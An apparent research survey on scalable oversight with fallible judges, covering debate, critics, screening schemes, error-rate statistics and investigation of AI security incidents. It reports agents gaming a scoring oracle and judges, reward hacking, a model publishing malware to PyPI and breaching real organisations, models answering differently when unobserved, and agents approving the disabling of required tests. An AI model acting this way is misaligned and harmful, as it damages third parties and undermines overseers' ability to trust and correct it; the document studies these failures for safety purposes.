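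AI agents achieved the highest PGR reported on human preference data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning existing methods on a pair of small Qwen models and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. One of the agents' best methods estimated how the teacher's error rate varied between examples, then corrected the labels most likely to be wrong.

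When Wen and colleagues tried this idea on Claude Sonnet 4.0, with Anthropic's own preference data and training systems, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. They suspect they did not draw out enough of what the model knew.

The agents could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR score calculated from those labels. Nobody would have such a score for a superhuman model on questions that people can't answer. The score of 0.97 therefore shows that a good method existed for these models and this data, but not that an overseer could have found it from the weak labels alone.

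### Does human supervision set an error floor?

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, makes the strongest claim that it does. The paper argues that a model trained mainly on human judgements will always have some excess error, however large the model or its dataset. The main proof has three steps:

1. With enough data, the student gets the best possible score against the human labels.
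2. Every predictor with that score is worse on the true task than the best possible predictor, by at least some amount *γ* greater than zero.
3. The student's excess error therefore never falls below *γ*.

The proof is valid, but its second step is an assumption that already contains the conclusion. The assumption is true when judges are consistently wrong on a recognisable set of questions, but not when 20% of labels are flipped at random. In that case, the best predictor of the labels is also the best predictor of the truth, and *γ* is zero.

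Rodriguez Dominguez lists annotation noise as one of three parts of the limit, alongside distorted preferences and meaning lost in compression. Noise does remove information. A label with a 20% chance of being flipped carries 0.28 bits about an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer, instead of 1 bit. But a student model can recover every answer by combining many such labels.

The paper makes the argument in six mathematical frameworks, and some versions are better than others. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, the paper states that any bias that differs between policies must lead to a worse choice of policy. A rater who doubles every difference in quality is a counterexample, because this bias differs between policies but doesn't change which policy is best.

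If two different truths would lead people to give exactly the same feedback, a student can't learn from that feedback which is correct. For example, if reviewers approve both safe code and code with a well-hidden flaw, a student can't learn the difference from their approvals.

The experiments do not establish a floor either. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models to choose the better of two answers, and all did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. With human labels alone they scored between 39.9% and 44.1%, so reversing every choice would have raised their scores. This looks more like a fault in the setup than a limit on human supervision. The paper also reports that adding scores from a language model matched or beat human labels alone at every dataset size, but its table shows that human labels alone did better for all three models at 8,000 examples.

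In two further tests, on school mathematics and programming, the additional signal was whether the answer was correct. Because this signal was effectively an answer key, it necessarily scored 100% on both tests when used alone. The human signal alone scored 69.6% in mathematics and 48.1% in programming. An equal mix of the two scored 98.3% in mathematics but stayed at 48.1% in programming. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes the lack of improvement in programming to the way the scores were rescaled before mixing.

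Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, gives a more precise bound. Suppose people want one of *M* equally likely things, and their feedback can carry at most *C* bits about which one. If any wrong guess counts as a complete failure, then

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}$$

With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits of feedback, the student must fail at least half the time. Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't overcome this limit if capacity stays fixed. This holds when the new labels repeat what people have already conveyed, as they do when raters share a blind spot. If each new judgement adds independent information, the total capacity grows with the number of labels and the lower bound on error falls.

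Human supervision can limit a student model, but the size of the limit depends on mistakes that people share and can't see, so it can't be derived from a general theorem.

### Training on outcomes that a program can check

Rodriguez Dominguez accepts that another source of information can remove the limit. A developer can run a program's tests, compare a calculation with a known result or pass a proof to a proof checker, and reward the model for success. As with Young's hidden bit, a few labels from a different source can provide information that no number of labels from the original source would. A model trained this way can become better than every available human judge.

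Automatic checks also have faults, as the errors in programming benchmarks show. A program usually gives the same result each time, so its mistakes don't average out. Training also gives a capable model an incentive to find them. In Wen and colleagues' study, some agents changed one answer at a time and checked whether their score rose, which revealed the true labels of the examples they were least sure about. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, bypassing both teacher and student. The team hadn't predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team tried to block them.

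Many tasks have no such check. Tests can show that code gives the expected outputs, but not that it is safe to run or that a model describes it honestly. Wen and colleagues say that most current alignment research has no outcome that a program can grade. Even when the outcome can be graded, a method may have to suit existing hardware and infrastructure, which is harder to score. Whether a chat answer is helpful depends partly on the reader's values.

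Developers can still use human judgement for these tasks, and they can use schemes such as debate to try to make it more accurate before training a model on it. Collecting more of the same judgements will average out the raters' random errors, but to find the mistakes the raters share, someone has to check a sample of the answers they all approved by a slower or more expensive method, such as running an experiment or waiting to see what happens.

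## What debate, critics and other checking schemes assume about mistakes

Researchers have proposed several schemes to make an overseer's verdict more accurate than a direct judgement of the whole answer. Two models can argue in front of the overseer, a critic can point out flaws, or a person can check a few randomly chosen parts of the work. All allow for mistakes by the model under review. They differ in whether they also allow for mistakes by the critic and the overseer, whether those mistakes have to be independent, and what happens if they do not become rarer as models improve.

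### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose one debater claims that a long program is safe. The other disputes one function, the first defends it, and the other then disputes one line of the defence. The argument narrows until the judge can settle it by reading a single line instead of the whole program.

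In theory, debate greatly extends what a limited judge can decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the 2018 result as showing that debaters who play optimally can answer any question in PSPACE for a judge with only polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that debate and related schemes assume a single person can correctly judge each small question. This assumption simplifies the theory and is not a prediction that people will be perfect judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) notes that the 2018 debate paper treats whether humans will understand the debates as a question for experiments.

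Random errors by a judge are a fairly small problem, because a majority vote over repeated verdicts can remove most of them. Doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 version of debate, extends the theory to judgements that vary at random.

Mistakes that the judge repeats are much worse, because the debaters influence which question the judge sees. Suppose the judge is consistently wrong on 1% of small questions, and an argument rests on 1,000 of them. The judge will be wrong about roughly ten, and a dishonest debater needs to steer the debate to only one of those.

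Debate also relies on an honest debater being able to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In the obfuscated arguments problem, the honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step, even when both debaters are equally capable. Making both more capable doesn't necessarily help, since the arguments can become more complicated too.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by restricting the arguments that the first debater, Alice, can use. Alice divides a claim into sub-claims and states which are true. The second debater, Bob, can dispute one of them or win immediately by showing that Alice's conclusion depends too heavily on individual sub-claims.

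For example, suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers on the subject support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the assumption is not justified, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice has lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from the two-thirds that she says support it, he finds a lie with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four. If Alice had said that 50 of 99 papers supported the assumption, Bob would win by pointing out that one mistake would reverse the conclusion.

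The debaters then argue about the chosen sub-claim in the same way. With three levels and a one-in-four chance at each, a single run has a 1/64 chance of exposing a false claim, so Bob needs 293 runs for a 99% chance of exposing it. If every claim had 99 sub-claims, checking all the final questions would take 970,299 judgements.

With this restriction, the conclusion can hold even if some sub-claims are wrong, whether or not the errors are independent. In the two-thirds example, the majority stays the same as long as fewer than a sixth of the papers are wrong. But the theory still doesn't account for a judge who makes mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct, and Li and colleagues' model works this way. If a real judge rejected 1% of true answers at random,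 an honest Alice would have a 95% chance of being wrongly rejected at least once in 293 runs. Rechecking each rejected answer would fix most of these errors, but not any that the judge repeats.

### Experiments with debaters and critics

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a simpler form of debate. One model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. They compared this with consultancy, in which only the proposer argues. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require a model to infer a rule from examples. The judge's score (macro-F1, out of 100) gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

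| Debating model | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic in these pairings was better than the judge at recognising right answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had checked the work in 67–82% of those it reached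 without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those it reached with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

Where debate helped, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. The judge had largely adopted the critic's verdicts, including its mistakes, most of which were approvals of wrong answers. The same model played both proposer and critic, so it could easily miss its own repeated errors. Rebuttals didn't help either, because in the successful pairings the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time.

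A wider gap in ability makes oversight harder. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 scaling study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games: the deception game Mafia, debate, finding a backdoor in code, and war games. At a fixed gap in playing strength, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in every game as the overseen model became stronger.

Whether the judge is a human or an AI model may also matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) takes its title from its main result, which came from debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Experiments with AI judges may therefore underestimate how much debate could help people.

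#### Training against a fallible judge

A judge's repeated mistakes become more harmful when its verdicts train a model, because the model can learn to exploit them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge assessed each answer eight times, and the average verdict determined the reward. Averaging reduced the judge's random errors, but without a critic, the model still learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

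Training with a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. It also kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, with accuracy staying near its peak. This second benefit was more useful, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs with no word limit, the judge favoured longer critiques, so the critic wrote much longer ones and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real problems. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

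### Repeated checks

A person who cannot check a whole argument may still be able to check parts of it. Suppose a claim has to pass five independent checks, each with a 30% chance of passing a false claim and a 2% chance of failing a true one. The probability that a false claim passes all five is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or 0.24%, while the probability that a true claim fails at least one is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 9.6%. Adding more checks lets fewer false claims through but rejects more true ones.

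The result for false claims depends heavily on whether the checks make independent mistakes. Suppose 10% of false claims have a flaw that none of the checks can detect, and each of the others has a 22% chance of passing any one check. The average pass rate is still 30%, but false claims now pass all five checks about 10% of the time, roughly 40 times as often as with independent mistakes. Adding more checks of the same kind would never bring this below 10%. Shared mistakes have the opposite effect on true claims. If the checker always wrongly rejects the same 2% of them, only those 2% fail, instead of 9.6%.

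Zhang and colleagues do not assume independence. They require limits that hold for every false claim, after every possible exchange with the model. Let *q* be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and *c* the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. The probability of a false pass in that round is then at most

$$1 - c\,(1-q)$$

The formula assumes the worst case, in which a badly performed check always passes. Each round's limit holds whatever happened in earlier rounds, so the product of the limits is a valid bound for the whole review. The person accepts the claim once this product falls to a chosen target. For a true claim, the model also has to respond adequately, so the chance of acceptance is at least the product of *c* and the model's reliability over all rounds.

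A random choice that the model cannot predict can provide such a limit. To check whether a matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, a person can pick a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is wrong, this test passes at most half the time, however capable the model is. Zhang and colleagues compare five of these tests with one full multiplication, given the same total effort and assumed rates of human error:

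| Method | Accepts a wrong product | Accepts a right product |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | At most 6.2% | At least 93.8% |
| Five random tests | At most 3.3% | At least 91.1% |
| Target | At most 5% | At least 90% |

The random tests meet both targets. The full multiplication would be exact if nobody made a mistake, but it misses one of them. This comparison depends on the assumed human reliability, which nobody has measured. A low average error rate among reviewers would not be enough, because a model could present accurate information in a form that makes a particular check harder.

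Random checks are also inefficient when a flaw affects only a small part of the work. If a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them, a random check has a 1% chance of selecting the broken one. If the reviewer performs 90% of checks correctly and the target is 5%, the schedule would have to pass more than 300 checks to be accepted.

Without prescribed checks, a weak checker may not help. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers and decided for itself what to challenge. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 15% of the wrong initial answers and 67% of the right ones unchanged. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones.

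### When two models agree

Jiang and colleagues propose disagreement resolution, in which two models try to agree on an answer before a weaker model judges it. The two models look for the point on which their arguments really differ, and either can adopt the other's answer. On questions that only one of the two had initially answered correctly, the judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, compared with 49.2% after a debate and 57.0% after reading independent arguments from both models.

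The theory behind the scheme assumes that two error rates are small. One is the chance that the judge rejects an answer on which the models agree. The other is the chance that, when the models still disagree, the judge chooses an answer that neither gave. Neither rate measures whether the verdict is true. GPT-4o-mini met the first assumption almost perfectly, adopting 605 of 607 agreed answers, but such a judge will also almost always pass a wrong answer that both models accept. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, so most of the remaining errors must have come from these "agreement traps".

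The scheme therefore depends on models rarely persuading each other of wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues show that if a model always chooses the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, its chance of being wrong is at most four times its Brier score. A Brier score of 0.10 guarantees only that the error rate is at most 40%, and a score above 0.25 guarantees nothing. The experiments also left out questions on which both models started with the same wrong answer and so had no disagreement to resolve.

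The judges contributed little. Always accepting the answer of the better model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time on average, slightly more often than the judges were.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, explain why a judge's accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight. A judge who believes everything a model says will be right 90% of the time if the model is, without having caught a single mistake. They propose measuring how much the model gains by arguing for the truth:

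$$\text{score difference} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability that the judge assigns to the model's answer when the model argues for the truth, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability when it argues for a falsehood. If these are 80% and 60%, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both are 100% and the difference is zero. Debate did best on this measure in a small test with 100 questions. The distinction between this measure and accuracy matters more as models improve, because a trusting judge becomes more accurate even if the oversight doesn't improve.

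### Screening and review

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for training that needs fewer resources. An auditor model screens every answer. All the answers it flags go to a judge, along with a random sample of the rest. The judge may be a person, a debate or another evaluator, and its verdict may be wrong. If the judge finds a mistake that the auditor missed, the developer can penalise both the auditor and the model that gave the answer.

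The penalties discourage wrong answers only if they fall on wrong answers often enough. Let *q*<sub>W</sub> and *q*<sub>R</sub> be the chances that a wrong answer and a right answer reach the judge, and let *t* and *f* be the chances that the judge then rejects them. Leaving aside accidental errors by the answering model, the condition is

$$\text{penalty} \times (q_W t - q_R f) > \text{gain from a wrong answer}$$

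Suppose the auditor never flags anything, 5% of answers go to the judge at random, and the judge rejects 80% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. A wrong answer then has a 4% chance of a penalty, so the penalty has to be more than 25 times the gain.

A judge that is only better than chance may not be good enough. Suppose the judge rejects 60% of the wrong answers it sees and 40% of the right ones, but a poor auditor sends it only 30% of the model's wrong answers and 50% of its right ones. The judge then penalises the model for 18% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, which rewards wrong answers.

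The random sample also helps the developer estimate how many mistakes the auditor misses. If one in 20 unflagged answers goes to the judge, each rejection in the sample represents about 20 unflagged answers that the judge would reject. But the estimate leaves out mistakes that the judge accepts.

Screening can break down because the model has improved. If an auditor earns one point for catching a mistake and loses 0.1 points for each audit, auditing is worthwhile only while more than 10% of answers are wrong. Agarwal and colleagues saw a similar breakdown in a programming experiment with fixed rewards. As correct solutions became common, the auditor stopped inspecting, and undetected failures dominated the results.

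Adjusting the rewards during training instead reduced the share of problems with a wrong solution from 62% to 29%, partly because the model declined more problems. These experiments used program tests to determine which solutions were right, so the results do not show how well the scheme works with a fallible judge.

### Breaking a judgement into parts

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that decomposition will always produce questions a person can settle. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to show that the next model is safe. People or agents then combine the results into an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal. Experts may disagree even about one of the smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed test model reveals about the next model.

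Combining the answers is also difficult, because their errors are correlated. Suppose there is at first a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, and then ten studies all clear it as safe. Each study would clear an unsafe model half the time and a safe model every time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.01%. But if there is a 10% chance that they share a false assumption that makes all of them clear any model, it falls only to about 1.1%, about 100 times higher.

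Greater capability may make such errors harder to find. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss, and agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues also expect some mistakes to differ from those people make, and some arguments to be too difficult for human reviewers to assess. In most sciences, later results expose many errors, but here an error could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone notices the error.

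The best reply is that the parts don't have to be easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is useful if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, and say that how often this is true in alignment research is an open question. But this condition may be too weak. If a claim rests on ten parts that all have to be true, and a judge has a 3% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others, there is a 26% chance of at least one error. Judging the whole claim directly with a 20% error rate would be more reliable.

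Li and colleagues' restriction on sensitive arguments strengthens the reply. Suppose a claim instead depends on whether most of nine studies support it, and six do. The same judge would have to misjudge at least two of those six to reverse the conclusion, which happens about 1.2% of the time. Experts can disagree about a few parts without casting doubt on the conclusion, as long as their errors don't all favor the same side.

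Evidence from human judges is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges identified some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Error-free judges and bounded errors

None of these schemes requires an error-free model, but some of the theoretical results assume an error-free judge. The rest assume a limit on how frequent or how large errors can be.

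| Scheme | Whose errors it allows for | Must errors be independent? | What has to hold as models improve | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, in theory | The debaters', but not repeated errors by the judge | No | An honest debater can still find the flaws | A false claim survives, or the debate reaches a question the judge gets wrong |
| Repeated checks, simple calculation | The checker's | Yes | The error rates stay the same | False claims with an undetectable flaw always pass |
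| Repeated checks, Zhang and colleagues | The model's and the checker's, within limits | No | The limits hold for every claim and exchange | The guarantee no longer applies |
| Disagreement resolution | Either model's, if the other corrects it | No, but shared errors pass | The models rarely agree on a wrong answer | The judge approves the agreed mistake |
| Screening and review | The auditor's and the judge's | No | Auditing stays worthwhile, and penalties still fall mainly on wrong answers | Mistakes go unnoticed, or training rewards them |
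| Decomposition | Some errors on the parts, if the conclusion is robust to them | No, but the overseer has to account for correlations | People can still judge the parts | The overseer becomes overconfident |

A limit on the size of overseers' errors can be useful even if the errors are not independent. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), several overseers score an agent's proposed action and a default action, and the differences between the scores add up to a penalty. If each overseer's scores are off by at most a known amount, the penalty is off by at most twice the sum of those amounts. With three overseers whose scores are each off by at most 0.1, the penalty can be off by up to 0.6. If the correct penalty for every harmful action is at least 1, blocking every action that receives a penalty of 0.4 or more will stop all the harmful ones, even if all three overseers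 err in the same direction. But the limit has to hold for every action in every situation, and an overseer who is accurate on average could still exceed it on a harmful action.

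## Setting tolerances and reading failures when errors never reach zero

A system that makes a million decisions a day with an error rate of 0.1% makes 1,000 errors a day. Whether that is acceptable depends mainly on how much harm each error does:

$$\text{tolerable error rate} = \frac{\text{acceptable loss per day}}{\text{decisions per day} \times \text{average harm per error}}$$

Suppose a model makes a million decisions a day and its operator can bear losses of $10,000 a day. If each error costs $10 to fix, the operator can tolerate an error rate of up to 0.1%. If each error costs $10,000, the operator can tolerate only one in a million. But if staff can catch 99% of these expensive errors in time to undo them for $10 each, the average cost falls to about $110. The tolerable rate then rises to about one in 11,000, which allows the same model about 91 times as many errors.

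This works well for frequent errors of similar size but badly for rare disasters. Suppose one in a million errors costs $10 billion instead of $10. At 1,000 errors a day, such a disaster happens about once every 1,000 days, so there is a 69% chance of seeing none in the first year. The error log would then look the same as that of a system whose errors all cost $10, although the expected losses are about 1,000 times higher.

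A low average failure rate can also hide a situation in which failure is likely. In July 2026, Anthropic reported on 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six runs, across three incidents, a model broke into a real organisation's systems, a rate of about one run in 23,500. Anthropic later simulated a similar test whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

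### How many checks it takes

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. A system has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 20,000 trials on average would pass only 22% of the time, and one that fails once in 100,000 would pass 74% of the time.

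To detect a small rise *d* in an error rate that was previously *p*, an overseer needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

checked decisions. The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it is real.

| What the overseer wants to show | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| The rate is below 1 in 10,000, after no failures | 30,000 |
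| The rate is below 1 in 10,000, after one failure | 47,000 |
| The rate has doubled from 0.10% to 0.20% | 9,000 |
| The rate has risen from 0.10% to 0.11% | 620,000 |
| The same small rise, with an imperfect checker | 14 million |

At 1,000 checks a day, the small rise would take about 20 months to detect, and the system would make about 60,000 extra errors in that time. This also assumes the overseer knows the old rate exactly.

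The imperfect checker in the last row catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions. It would flag 1.069% of decisions before the rise and 1.076% after it, and most of those flags would be false alarms. If the checker's false alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.007% instead, the overseer would see the same increase in flags.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when the checker can miss errors. If the checker has a 70% chance of catching any given failure, the overseer needs about 43,000 clean trials instead of 30,000. If it can never recognise one kind of failure, no number of clean trials can show that this kind is rare. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and one of them contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

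Trials are often less independent than they look. If testers run 300 scenarios 100 times each, and a failure repeats every time its scenario comes up, the 30,000 runs count as only 300 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1% rather than 0.01%.

Testing alone can't show that the most serious failures are rare enough. Aviation regulators conventionally require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, showing this through testing would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers therefore have to rely on arguments about the design as well as on its record.

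### People and agents who stop looking

Inspectors get worse at finding errors as errors become rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find a target object in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer may therefore miss a much smaller share of errors on a test full of faulty answers than in real use.

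People also defer to a system that is usually right. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by showing radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

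One remedy is to plant known errors among the real cases, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. This makes errors less rare and measures how many of the planted ones inspectors miss, but it can't measure how often they miss a kind of error that nobody thought to plant.

AI agents may check less when others share the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible on the data provided. Some runs used a single agent, and others used a manager agent with eight programmer agents, all running the same model. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis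 cases than the single agents' programs, by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than about 5 points for two weaker models.

Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead who could change any part of the program.

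The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour was given each run's result before it read the transcripts, so it may have been more likely to label bad runs as neglectful. Some of the gap may also reflect a different trade-off between cost and missed cases, since no program could meet both goals. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in that task for only one of the five models.

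Such lapses are avoidable even in larger teams. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), models checked the work logs of sixteen teammates for misconduct. Google's Argon wrongly reported that all was well in 6% of runs, while OpenAI's Astra and Sol read all sixteen logs every time. Agreement among teammates also affected some decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 approved a request to disable a required software test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43–48% when several others supported the request.

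### Bad luck, mistakes and wrong aims

To decide whether a failure was unavoidable, an investigator has to compare the model's choice with the evidence it had at the time. In the 80/20 task, if one label has a 70% chance of being right given that evidence, a model that chooses it has done as well as possible and a model that chooses the other has made a mistake, whichever label turns out to be right.

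If the model could have done better, the next question is whether correct information would have changed its behaviour. A model that stops once it has the right facts probably made a correctable mistake, but if it continues, something is wrong with its goals or with the risks it will take to pursue them. Anthropic used this kind of test in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

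In each of the four incidents, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

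This could have been an honest mistake caused by false instructions, and Anthropic's July report did say that the incidents were closer to operational failures. In September it changed its assessment after several further tests:

- **Could the model recognise the evidence?** Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of the system output on its own. They judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1%.
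- **Did stronger evidence change its actions?** Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to the attack, with clearer signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on acting outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, as before.
- **What did stop it?** An unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet always stopped the original upload. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.
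- **Did its answers depend on who would read them?** The model admitted possible harm in 13% of answers to ordinary follow-up questions and 27% when told that its answer would be private.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found weak signs of unexpressed doubts, but did not treat them as decisive.

Anthropic concluded that the model had been biased in reading the evidence and reckless in pursuing its task, neither of which requires concealment. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, which all count against a secret plan. But an agent can be willing to do unacceptable harm even while pursuing the right goal.

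The charge of recklessness seems justified, because better evidence changed the model's writing much more than its actions. The evidence that it secretly knew the truth is much weaker. The reruns also started partway through the attack, so the model may have been continuing a pattern already in its context. METR has agreed to investigate independently, which matters because Anthropic was assessing its own models.

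The same tests led to a different conclusion about Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model identified the company as real but treated the attack as permitted. Further proof that the company was real made little difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which the model engaged with the company's site from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. This looks more like a correctable mistake about permission, although failing to check was still reckless.

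### Why one failure proves little

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has harmful aims, and such a model would make a particular error twice as often as a well-meaning one. Seeing the error once raises the chance only to about 2%. If the error were a hundred times as likely from a model with harmful aims, the chance would rise to about 50%. The kind of error therefore matters more than the harm it does when judging a model's aims. In OpenAI's replay of past cases with new monitoring, all the misaligned actions that the monitoring missed were judged low-severity. In one, the model tried to connect to other employees' computing environments without a good reason. This did little harm, but it is better evidence of how the model treats limits than a more harmful arithmetic mistake would be.

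A single good outcome can also mislead. In the third incident, an internal research model recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Anthropic had warned in July against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. Rerunning a transcript with small changes partly solves this problem by turning one event into many trials.

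Failures still need to be investigated when a task has a known error floor. The floor predicts how many errors to expect and roughly where they should occur, but it can't show that any particular error is innocent. Suppose the floor is 0.1%, and a model that has reached it starts sabotaging ten of the million decisions it makes each day. Its error rate rises from 0.100% to 0.101%, which would take about 62 million checked decisions to detect. An investigator would do better to look for a pattern in the errors. If ordinary errors favour a certain supplier half the time, ten in a row would all favour it by chance only once in 1,024 times.

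### Limiting the harm

Operators can limit the harm from errors without knowing how many are unavoidable. When an action is reversible, someone only has to notice the error before it is too late to undo it. Delayed payments, backups and gradual software releases all give people more time to do so.

The speed of the response matters as much as detection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out several layers of protection so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit the harm. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes a September case in which an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate 3 minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35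 seconds of an order. A system making a million decisions a day would make about 104,000 in two and a half hours and about 400 in 35 seconds.

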